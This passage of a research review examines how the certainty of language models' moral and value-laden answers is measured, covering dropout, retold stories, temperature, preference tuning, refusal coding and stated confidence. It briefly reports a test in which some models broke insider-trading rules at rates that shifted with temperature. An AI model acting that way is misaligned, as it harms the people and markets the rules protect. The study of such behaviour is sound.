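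Kwon and colleagues then tried to make the models less certain with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but the researchers kept it on while the models answered. It removed 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each earlier token influences the next. The researchers estimated how much each of the nine attributes affected who survived, and measured the distance between each model's nine numbers and the human ones. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human numbers, seven moved further away and one did not change. The largest gain was in Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B, whose distance fell from 1.81 to 1.30.

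Kwon and colleagues' breakdown of entropy does not support their conclusion that reducing overconfidence can bring models closer to human judgments. They split total entropy as Scherrer and colleagues do, but average over scenarios instead of question forms. One part is the average entropy within each scenario, which is what answer entropy measures, and the other reflects how much the answer depends on the scenario. Dropout raised the total and the part that reflects dependence on the scenario, but did not detectably change the entropy within scenarios.

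A model that picks Case 1 with a probability of 0.9 in every scenario has a total entropy of 0.47 bits. If it picked Case 1 with a probability of 0.9 in half of the scenarios and Case 2 with a probability of 0.9 in the rest, its total entropy would rise to 1 bit, although it would be just as certain in each scenario. The experiment therefore shows that random disturbance made answers depend more on the scenario and moved most models closer to average human choices. It cannot show what happens when a model becomes less certain about a dilemma, because the models did not become less certain on average.

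Noise may also reduce the distance by weakening a model's preferences, which might then count as progress. A model that answered at random would have nine effects of zero, and these could be closer to the human numbers than strong preferences in the wrong direction. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3 8B originally favoured saving fewer people and shifted towards saving more. But its preferences about fitness, gender and social status became weaker, as they would with added noise.

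The human numbers are averages over many people, so they are weak evidence of how certain any one person is. If 70% of people would save the younger group and 30% would not, each person may still be entirely sure of their choice. A model that saves the younger group with a probability of 0.7 would then match the population average but be less certain than any individual.

### Retelling the story and changing the task

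*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests whether answers are stable under larger changes than reordering the options. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models gave one of five verdicts on each post: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post does not allow a judgment. A fifth model then rewrote each post in eleven ways while keeping the central conflict. Surface edits changed a trivial detail or added or removed a sentence. Persuasion cues added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Changes of viewpoint retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon.

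On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the text of the posts the same and changed the task. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system message (a separate block of text that sets up the conversation), or gave no instructions and had another model classify the free-form advice. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. Its second column shows how often a model's verdicts differed when it judged the same unaltered post three times.

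| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Change of viewpoint | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |

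van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the effect of surface edits (7.5% overall) as no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency, since three runs failed to agree in 8.3% of cases. The comparison is too generous to the models. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from their majority. If a model wavers between two verdicts, the new run differs only one-third to two-thirds as often, or in roughly 3% to 6% of cases. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own.

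Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect than the surface edits, altering 24.3% of verdicts overall. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under the surface edits but changed with the viewpoint. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may be reasonable, because a retelling can alter how much responsibility a character seems to bear.

Small cues could also change the verdict in a close case. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. The original post ended with him asking whether he was at fault, and three of the four models blamed no one. Three models blamed him when the post instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

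The paper calls changes to the task the biggest source of instability, but the comparison is uneven because these tests used a smaller sample with more fragile cases, which raises the rates of change. That sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set of posts blamed only the other party, and these were the most stable. The figures for free-form advice also include classification errors, since two people who sorted 100 such replies into the five verdicts agreed on only 66% of them. Even so, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when only the position of its instructions changed, which is hard to reconcile with a settled verdict on each case.

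Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on this sample. When reasoning traces showed a model re-checking its conclusion in all three versions of the task, its verdicts agreed across versions only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when none did. Re-checking seems to be a sign that a case is close.

### Does low entropy predict a stable verdict?

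The same study comes close to the test of stability that value-laden questions require. For 200 posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected fifteen verdicts from each model at a temperature of 0.4. They computed entropy from fourteen of these and used the fifteenth as the baseline, then checked how often the verdict changed when they changed the post. Verdicts changed more often for posts with higher entropy, with correlations ranging from .23 for GPT-4.1 to .49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, .37 to .71, but the paper describes a procedure only for the lower figures.

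Much of this relationship may be sampling noise. The researchers' statistical model predicts that verdicts with an entropy of about 0.93 bits will change 35% to 55% of the time when the post is altered. A language model that splits 65 to 35 between two verdicts has that entropy, and two of its runs on the same post would differ 46% of the time. For verdicts with an entropy of about 0.12 bits, the predicted rate of change is 15% to 25%, but two runs on the same post should differ only 3% of the time. Most changes at low entropy therefore come from the new presentation. Near-zero entropy shows that a model will repeat its verdict on the same text, but it is much weaker evidence that the verdict will stay the same when the story is told differently.

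### Consistency across topics and languages

Someone with a settled view of euthanasia should give compatible answers to related questions about it. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested models for this kind of consistency with about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on a topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages (English, Chinese, German and Japanese). GPT-4 generated the questions and labelled topics as controversial or uncontroversial.

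Their inconsistency score measures how far the answer probabilities for a set of questions lie from a central distribution. It is 0 if all the distributions are the same and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between two answers. For related questions on controversial US topics, the average score was 0.19 for Llama 3 70B, 0.12 for its base version, and 0.29 for 84 people.

Llama 3's scores varied widely around their average, with about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Human participants' scores also ranged widely, from 0 to 0.44. The untuned version of Llama 3 varied less, scoring about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while the difference for GPT-4o was only about 17%.

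The larger models were about as consistent as people, or more so, across paraphrases and within topics. Moore and colleagues also found them fairly consistent across languages, but had no human results for comparison. Most models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. Stability AI's Japanese model, for instance, was 57% more consistent within topics on multiple-choice questions.

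The comparison with people favours the models, however, because each human answer counts as a probability of 0 or 1, while a model's answer can lie anywhere between. A person who changes from yes to no gets the maximum inconsistency score, but a model that moves from 60% yes to 40% yes gets less than a sixth of that, even though its preferred answer has also changed. A model that is evenly split on every question scores 0, or perfectly consistent. A model can therefore score as highly consistent whether it has a firm view or no view, which also complicates the finding that untuned models are more consistent. Researchers would need to report entropy as well to tell the two apart.

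These results seem to conflict with MoralChoice, where sensitivity to wording hardly depended on how ambiguous the scenarios were, but the studies made different kinds of changes. MoralChoice varied the order of the actions and the answer format, which can affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the subject. Moore and colleagues varied what the questions asked about a topic, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied how a story reads. These last two kinds of change can affect answers more when a case is contested.

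### From a profile of answers to a held view

A survey can show which answers a model gives to a list of questions, how concentrated those answers are, and which of them stay the same under a given set of changes. It can also test whether the answers are consistent with one another. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models about five moral issues in 161 rounds, each time restricting the combinations of answers they could choose from. If a model has a stable ranking of these combinations, its choices should not contradict one another. Seven models were more coherent than 95% of simulated datasets with random choices. About two of the 39 would pass this test by chance, so some models' answers do have structure, but most models did not pass.

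Even coherent and certain answers do not show that a model holds a view. Shi and Scherrer describe models with low entropy and high consistency as having a fixed opinion, but a model that had learned a stock reply to a familiar kind of question would also have low entropy and high consistency. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value. A held view should also persist after an objection or through a long conversation, which MoralChoice could not test because it asked every question in a fresh conversation. Scherrer and colleagues list this among the survey's limitations, since users often build on earlier exchanges.

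It is also unclear whether models act on their answers. In MoralChoice, a model in the role of a driver, a doctor or a prison guard answers the question "Which of the following would you do?", but its answer has no consequences. Seror says that his study does not address whether a stated moral view carries over into action or advice outside the survey. Finding out would require giving the model a matching choice later, which none of these five surveys does.

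## How temperature, preference tuning and refusals change the measured certainty

The certainty that a survey measures depends partly on how the model leans on each question. It also depends on the sampling temperature, how developers trained the model after pre-training, and how the researcher counts replies that pick neither option.

### Temperature

The formula that turns logits into probabilities, called the softmax, first divides each logit by the temperature T:

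p(i) = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σ exp(lⱼ / T), summed over every token j in the vocabulary

Here lᵢ is the logit of token i. Dividing the probability of option A by that of option B cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves:

log-odds of A over B = (l_A − l_B) / T

Temperature therefore widens or narrows the gap between two options. The table shows the result for a gap of 2, counting only the two options.

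| Temperature | Probability of the favoured option | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The model and the question are the same in every row. Dividing the gap by a positive temperature can't change its sign, so the favoured option stays ahead at every temperature, but the apparent certainty ranges from weak to complete. Greedy decoding, which most services offer as "temperature 0", always picks the token with the highest logit. A model then gives the same answer every time whether the gap is 0.01 or 10, so its certainty can't be measured from its answers.

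Changing the temperature is only guaranteed to preserve the order of single tokens, not the order of answer options that several tokens can express. If option A has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each and option B has one token with 0.4, A has a total probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1, but greedy decoding picks B because its token is the most likely. Similarly, in reasoning models, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and greedy decoding follows just one trace, which may end in an answer that most sampled traces would not reach.

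Limits on sampling can have the same effect as a low temperature. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, a common setting called top-p. A gap of 2 gives the favoured option a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.97 at 0.6. If the software applies the limit after the temperature, as it usually does, the other option would never appear in the samples, and the model would look completely certain.

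Studies of value-laden questions disagree about how much temperature matters, mostly because they measured different things. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values built on short scenarios, found that varying the temperature within the vendors' recommended ranges barely changed how models ranked the values. However, a ranking can stay the same while the answers behind it become much more or less concentrated.

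*SaGE* (2024) found that models' moral consistency across paraphrases did not depend on temperature, and concluded that consistency is an intrinsic property of a model. A score could also stay flat if it combines entropy within question forms with disagreement between forms, because the two can change in opposite directions. For example, the mixed model described earlier picks action 1 with a probability of 0.9 in three question forms and 0.1 in the other three. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. The entropy within forms falls from 0.47 to 0.10 bits and the disagreement between forms rises from 0.53 to 0.90 bits, so the total stays at 1 bit.

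Temperature matters most when certainty is measured by counting how often a model makes a particular choice. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models on an insider-trading scenario at several temperatures and recorded how often they broke the rules. Changing the temperature moved one model's rate by up to 48 percentage points. Rates for DeepSeek and Qwen rose by an order of magnitude, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused the scenario at every temperature.

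The softmax formula predicts both patterns, at least for a one-token choice. An option whose logit is 2.3 below the top option's has a probability of 1% at a temperature of 0.5 and 9% at a temperature of 1. An option whose logit is 10 below stays under 1% even at a temperature of 2.

### Comparing models and reporting results

Using the same temperature does not make two models comparable. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all at a temperature of 1. Each model first rated both courses of action on numerical scales, which gave its stance on each dilemma from −1 to 1. Huang then examined how the stance translated into a forced choice. Leaving out a term for the effect of wording, the equation is:

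probability of choosing the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−stance / s))

The quantity s, which Huang calls decisiveness, takes the place of temperature in the formula, but it describes how sharply a model turns its own ratings into verdicts, with a smaller s meaning sharper verdicts. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the models and their reasoning settings. With a mild stance of 0.2, a model would choose the favoured action 99.9% of the time at the lowest s and 55% of the time at the highest. A test on an open-weight model supported treating s as separate from temperature. The estimated temperature was about 1, as it should have been, while s was about 0.3 and roughly halved when the model reasoned first.

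Low entropy can come from a strong stance or from a general tendency to answer decisively. It can also hide sensitivity to wording, because a decisive model gives the same answer to every wording of a dilemma unless the options are closely balanced. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that Huang's data give only loose bounds on how much wording could influence it.

When the provider of a hosted model hides token probabilities, researchers have to sample answers, and the results depend on settings they may not control. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used a temperature of 0 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 but each provider's default for Claude and GPT models. Anthropic's interface does not allow a temperature of 0 when extended thinking is on, and OpenAI's has a non-zero default. A difference in consistency between Claude and Gemini in that study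 could come from the settings alone.

A researcher who knows the temperature can use the formula to undo its effect when the answer is a single token. A model that picks one option 95 times in 100 at a temperature of 0.7 has log-odds of 2.94 for that option. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 2.06, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89 at a temperature of 1. The correction fails if all hundred answers agree, because any sufficiently large log-odds could produce that result. If the temperature is fixed but unknown, all the log-odds are off by the same unknown factor. The researcher can still compare one model's certainty across questions, but can't compare it with another model's.

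A study of certainty should report the temperature, any top-p limit, the reasoning setting, the number of samples and the split of answers to each question. A temperature of 1 is the natural choice where the service allows it, because it leaves the logits unchanged. Results from temperature 0 alone can show which option a model favours, but not by how much. Repeating the test at a second temperature shows how much the results depend on the choice of temperature. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), for example, ran its main experiments on values at temperature 0 and repeated one of them with four models at 0.5 and 1.

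### How tuning concentrates answers

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and continue with preference tuning. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the probabilities that a standard form of preference tuning would produce if it worked perfectly:

tuned p(y | x) ∝ base p(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

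Here r is the reward for giving answer y to question x, and β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base model, meaning the model after pre-training alone. For two answers, this becomes:

log-odds after tuning = log-odds before tuning + β × difference in reward

A small majority among the people who judge answers can thus become a high probability in the model, even if none of them feels strongly. Suppose 55% of them prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B. In the usual statistical model of such judgments, the difference in reward between A and B is the log-odds of that preference, ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the base model gave A and B equal probability and β is 10, tuning adds 2 to the log-odds of A. The model then gives A with a probability of 0.88, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If β is 20, the probability is 0.98 and the entropy is 0.13 bits.

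Preference tuning can reverse a model's preference as well as change its strength, because it adds to the log-odds, whereas temperature only multiplies them by a positive number. For example, a base model that favours B with a probability of 0.73 has log-odds of −1 for A. If tuning adds 2, the log-odds become 1 and the model favours A with a probability of 0.73.

### Before-and-after comparisons

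In a well-known early comparison, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 measured the model's calibration on factual questions before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that tuning harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same in six newer open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They measured the average gap between the probability a model gave to an option and how often options given that probability were correct. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, which labels text as the user's or the model's.

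| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap after tuning, no chat format | Gap after tuning, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base version, by about five percentage points on average in the chat format, but its probabilities were less trustworthy. Models also reported more confidence in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own instead of the user's, by an average of 0.16 to 0.27 depending on how the researchers asked. Any study that shows a model its earlier answer and asks how sure it is may record some of this effect.

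According to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), early studies by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback also concentrates probability on a few answers to opinion survey questions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compared base and tuned models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one of which asked for opinions on global issues. Every base model had higher average entropy than the tuned models, which usually put most of their probability on one or two options. Tuning made models too certain on factual questions, but these studies could not show whether the added certainty was excessive here, because these questions had no answer key.

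Base models are also hard to use as a starting point because they have not learned to answer questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) asked three base models to choose among numbered options. All three chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so the paper excluded these answers from its analysis of values. It recorded only the option with the highest logit, so a slight lead for the first position would be enough to produce this result.

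Examples in the prompt can teach a base model the format without changing its parameters, so *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) adds three. Examples can also make the answers more consistent. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) collected five answers from Llama 2 to each question in a contested set. The tuned version's answers were much more consistent than the base version's, but the base version's also became more consistent when the prompt showed how to respond. Some of the certainty that researchers attribute to tuning may therefore come from the model learning what kind of answer to give.

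Studies that follow a model through each stage of training show that preference tuning is often not the main cause of lost diversity in its answers. Karouzos and colleagues generated sixteen answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over fifteen tasks. In the version that reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and preference tuning removed another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the two stages removed 38% and 23%. Versions trained with reinforcement learning but neither of those stages kept 93%.

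In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for value-laden questions. They sampled five answers to each of 550 questions at many points during the training of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 in the smaller Llama model, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supporting answer by 0.15.

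Preference tuning on a standard dataset then had smaller effects. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express almost the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's stance. In the formula above, this would make the difference in reward between opposing stances close to zero. Still, one of three tuning methods raised support on climate change by 0.27, and all three made neutral answers less common on each of the three topics reported. These are averages over questions, so they show where a model leans on a topic but not how consistently it answers any one question.

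### A firmer value or a narrower output?

A model that holds a value more firmly after tuning should lean the same way whenever that value is at stake, including on new topics and in new formats. If tuning only narrows the output, the model should give less varied answers in general, even to questions unrelated to values.

Dierking and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can make a value firmer. Each of their questions describes an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural divide such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of six divides, then tested the models on new questions, averaging over both orders of the options. Early in training, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all of these questions. The effect was about as strong on work and family,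 two subjects left out of training. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although all the training used multiple choice, so they had learned more than a preference for a letter or a stock phrase.

The models in the same experiment also narrowed as training continued. They became less able to answer from the opposing side when instructed to, and less able to recognise which answer that side would give. Refusing the instruction accounted for only a small share of the failures. Conviction alone probably doesn't explain this loss, since a convinced individualist can usually say what a collectivist would choose.

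Dierking and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 on recognition questions for both sides. Its ability to recognise and follow either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while it mostly kept its trained leaning. The leaning and the narrowing are therefore partly separate effects of the earlier training. That training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows that tuning can create a general leaning, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary model's certainty arises this way.

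Other evidence favours the explanation that training narrows a model's output. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, about 200 times each. The base model never chose "serendipity", but after supervised fine-tuning the word was the most common answer, at 14%, and later stages reduced it to 2%. Few people would call this a value, but a survey of favourite words would have recorded a preference that appeared and then largely disappeared during training. Karouzos and colleagues also found that diversity fell on every kind of task, including mathematics. The overconfidence on factual questions supports the same explanation, because certainty increased by more than any gain in accuracy.

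Diversity may fall more on prompts about values. In the Olmo version that reasons, it fell by 78% on prompts about contested topics, compared with 62% for the average task after the first stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to training on answers from only two other models, which could not represent the range of perspectives. They found that this version's answers still often contradicted one another even though the phrasing had converged, so similar wording is a poor guide to whether a model takes the same side each time. They could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several real stances or incoherence.

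For most tuned models, the added certainty probably reflects both a general narrowing of answers and some real change in leaning, but existing comparisons don't measure how much each contributes. Scherrer and colleagues could not test whether tuning explained the commercial models' certainty because they had no base versions to compare. A better test would measure entropy before and after tuning on both value-laden questions and arbitrary ones, such as picking a word or a number. Only a larger drop on the value-laden questions would suggest that tuning had done more than narrow answers in general.

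### How the coding of refusals changes entropy

Refusal training also complicates measurement, because the entropy of a model's replies depends on how refusals are counted. For example, a model asked the same question ten times might refuse six times and choose action 1 four times. If the researcher drops the refusals, the remaining replies are unanimous and the entropy is 0 bits, which indicates complete certainty. If refusal counts as its own category, the split is 60 to 40 and the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit for two categories.

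MoralChoice excludes refusals and other invalid replies. If a question form yields no valid reply, each action gets a probability of 0.5. The table compares this method with one that counts refusals as a separate category, using ten replies to one question form.

| Replies | Entropy under MoralChoice's rule (bits) | Entropy with refusal as a category (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for action 1, 6 refusals | 0 | 0.97 |
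| 1 for action 1, 9 refusals | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 refusals | 1 | 0 |
| 2 for each action, 6 refusals | 1 | 1.37 |
| 5 for each action, no refusals | 1 | 1 |

MoralChoice's rule gives ten refusals out of ten the same entropy as an even split between the two actions, even though the model behaved consistently. If the model refuses nine times and chooses an action once, it appears certain, but if it refuses all ten times, it appears maximally uncertain. When the researcher averages over question forms, refusals can also look like sensitivity to wording. A model that always chooses action 1 in three forms and always refuses in the other three would have a total entropy of 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 bits would count as disagreement between forms.

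Treating refusal as a category avoids the cliff but combines two questions: whether the model answers, and what it chooses when it does. If R is the share of refusals, the entropy splits exactly:

entropy with refusal as a category = entropy of refusing or answering + (1 − R) × entropy of the choices among answers

For two votes each way and six refusals, the total entropy is 0.97 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.37 bits. The first term is the entropy of whether the model answers or refuses, and the second is the entropy among its answers, weighted by the share of responses that are answers. Predicting what a model will do when a task forces a choice requires the entropy among answers, while predicting whether it will respond at all requires the refusal rate.

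These choices could have affected MoralChoice's results on ambiguous scenarios, where five models refused relatively often. One of them, Google's text-bison-001, was also among the four certain models that largely agreed with one another. Dropping some of a model's refusals leaves fewer replies, which tends to make the model look more certain. Entering 0.5 when all replies are refusals makes it look less certain. Readers can't tell which effect was larger without the separate counts.

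A refusal can also be mistaken for a moral choice. In the insider-trading scenario, the three models that always refused had violation rates close to zero, but this does not show that they would have declined to trade on the tip if they had accepted the task.

### Neutral answers and prompts that forbid refusal

Scherrer and colleagues tried to prevent refusals by starting each prompt with an instruction to give only the permitted answers and not to begin a reply with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model". Some models refused anyway. Small models often copied "I cannot" from the instruction and then continued with random text. The researchers did not count these replies as refusals on the clear scenarios.

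Instructing a model not to refuse can reveal a leaning that refusal training normally hides. But a model with no leaning must also pick an option, and its choice may then depend on the order of the options. Forced answers are better evidence of a hidden leaning if they stay the same when the options are swapped and the wording changes. Researchers should run the questions with and without the instruction, since the version without it is closer to what users see.

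Neutral answers need their own category because, unlike refusals, they address the question. In the study of Llama 2 on contested questions, most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no, but the tuned model shifted strongly towards presenting both sides. A model that always presents both sides has an entropy of 0 bits over the categories "yes", "no" and "both", even though it never takes a side.

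Huang's study shows that a prompt can invite a model to commit without forbidding any kind of reply. Models read a dilemma and stated their decision in their own words, with no answer options. Two other models then classified each reply as favouring one course, favouring the other or making no clear commitment, and Huang recorded refusals separately. Both classified 97.5% of 23,035 replies as committed. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether a reply committed at all, rather than which course it favoured. Coding errors are therefore most likely at the boundary between a neutral answer and a weak preference, so a check by human readers is most useful there.

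For each question, a study should report how many times the model chose each action, stayed neutral, refused or gave an unreadable reply. It should compute entropy over the actions using only the replies in which the model chose one. If a model refuses ten times out of ten, the study should report its certainty about the action as "not measured" and its refusal rate as 100%.

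## How well the three measures agree

If token probability, answer entropy and verbalized confidence reflect the same certainty, they should usually agree on which questions the model is certain about. Some agreement between token probability and answer entropy is guaranteed, because when an answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, repeated sampling only estimates probabilities the model has already computed. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes token probabilities as a possible approximation of the answer frequencies over many identical queries. The model generates verbalized confidence as separate text, so comparing it with the other two is a stronger test of whether the measures reflect the same certainty.

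### A direct test on values

In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared verbalized confidence with the consistency of repeated answers in four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a questionnaire, the models read 40 short portraits of people, such as a man who wants to be rich, and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. They also answered questions about 1,613 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a son plays computer games instead of doing his homework. One parent wants to talk it over with him (benevolence), and the other wants to ban games until the homework is done (conformity). For each scenario, the models chose which value should come first and then which action to take.

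Each model answered every question ten times, each time rating from 0 to 1 how firm it was in its choice. This rating concerns clarity more than correctness. The table shows the share of questions on which the ten answers were not all the same, and the correlation between consistency and average confidence.

| Model | Questionnaire: answers changed | Correlation | Value choice: answers changed | Correlation | Action choice: answers changed | Correlation |
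|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0.28 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | −0.36 | 29.3% | 0.20 | 29.3% | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | – | 0.6% | −0.05 | 0.4% | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | −0.03 | 34.1% | −0.06 | 27.0% | 0.10 |

Three cells are blank because a correlation requires both quantities to vary. GLM4-9B never changed its answer to any scenario, and Mistral-7B never changed its answer to any portrait, so their consistency did not vary in those cases. Mistral-7B's correlations on the scenarios are almost as uninformative, because its answers changed on only about ten of the 1,613 value choices and six of the action choices.

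The questionnaire results are also weak evidence, because with only 40 items, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.3 in either direction. The scenarios include so many questions that Llama-3-8B's correlations on them are too large to be chance, but a correlation of 0.30 means confidence accounts for only 9% of the variation in consistency. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answers about as often as Llama-3-8B, but its confidence was almost unrelated to when it changed them.

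Consistency depended on the answer format. GLM4-9B's answers changed on every six-point portrait but on none of the two-option scenarios. When Du and colleagues added four options to the scenarios, including a neutral one and a refusal to take a stance, GLM4-9B's answers changed on 57% of the scenarios. Qwen2.5-7B became slightly more consistent when given the extra options, so adding options does not always lower consistency.

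### Repeating an answer without keeping it

Mistral-7B gave each portrait the same rating all ten times, but it kept only about 21% of its ratings after small changes to the prompt. A model that picked one of the six ratings at random would keep about 17%. Mistral-7B therefore resembles the form-driven model described earlier.

The 21% figure probably describes the most disruptive change. In Du and colleagues' results, averaged over the questionnaire's ten values, Mistral-7B kept about 76% of its ratings when the prompt contained spelling errors, 56% when it was paraphrased and 34% when the order, labels or content of the options changed. Its ratings therefore depended more on how the options appeared than on the portrait's wording. A low temperature could also have produced the perfect repetition, but the paper does not report the temperature.

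Mistral-7B reported zero confidence on eight portraits, although it gave each one the same resemblance rating all ten times. Six of the eight describe people who value power, conformity or tradition, the three values that scored lowest in its answers. The zeros may therefore reflect low resemblance to the portraits instead of low certainty. If so, the confidence ratings partly measure the attitude itself and can't serve as a separate measure of certainty.

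Du and colleagues also had a second copy of each model argue against the first one's answer for up to nine rounds. Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9% of the scenarios after a single round. Across the four models, higher confidence was associated with greater resistance in ten of twelve comparisons, with correlations of up to 0.56. These are the study's most encouraging results, but the average confidence scores appear to include ratings given during the argument. Confidence tended to rise over the rounds in three of the four models, so holding out for longer would itself raise a model's average. The correlations therefore do not establish that initial confidence predicts resistance.

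Du and colleagues tested four small models from 2024, using one confidence prompt and one theory of values. Their results show that a model's stated confidence need not follow its consistency on value-laden questions, but not how often this happens in other models. The researchers caution that the results may not extend to other small models, let alone much larger ones.

### Stated confidence and token probability in 30 models

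Larger comparisons mostly use questions with correct answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from grammar to general knowledge. It compared the probability of the option each model selected with the confidence the model reported on a scale from 0 to 10.

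When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between them was 0.48. Across individual questions, it was only 0.135 on average. The averages correlate partly because tuned models score higher than base models on both measures, which does not show which of a model's answers are firm. Among the tuned models alone, even the averages were unrelated (−0.005). A study of whether certainty moderates the link between stated values and behaviour relies on differences between questions, so 0.135 is the relevant figure.

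Much of the weakness in the correlation comes from a lack of variation. The tuned models gave their chosen option an average probability of about 0.88, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for the base models, and their stated confidence was also close to the top of the scale. Models whose stated confidence varied more tended to show a stronger correlation between it and token probability, but this variation also increased the average gap between the two.

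Irrelevant remarks also changed the ratings. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with praise, criticism or nonsense added before the question. All three types of remark raised average confidence and lowered its correlation with token probability, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect their token probabilities brought no detectable improvement.

Zhang and colleagues compared confidence with semantic entropy, estimated from five replies, on questions that models answered in their own words. In ten tuned Llama and Mistral models, higher confidence went with lower entropy on trivia questions, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.59. On questions about a passage in a conversation, the correlations were only −0.02 to 0.25. They suggest the difference may arise because trivia questions have clearer answers.

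### A comparison that changed two things at once

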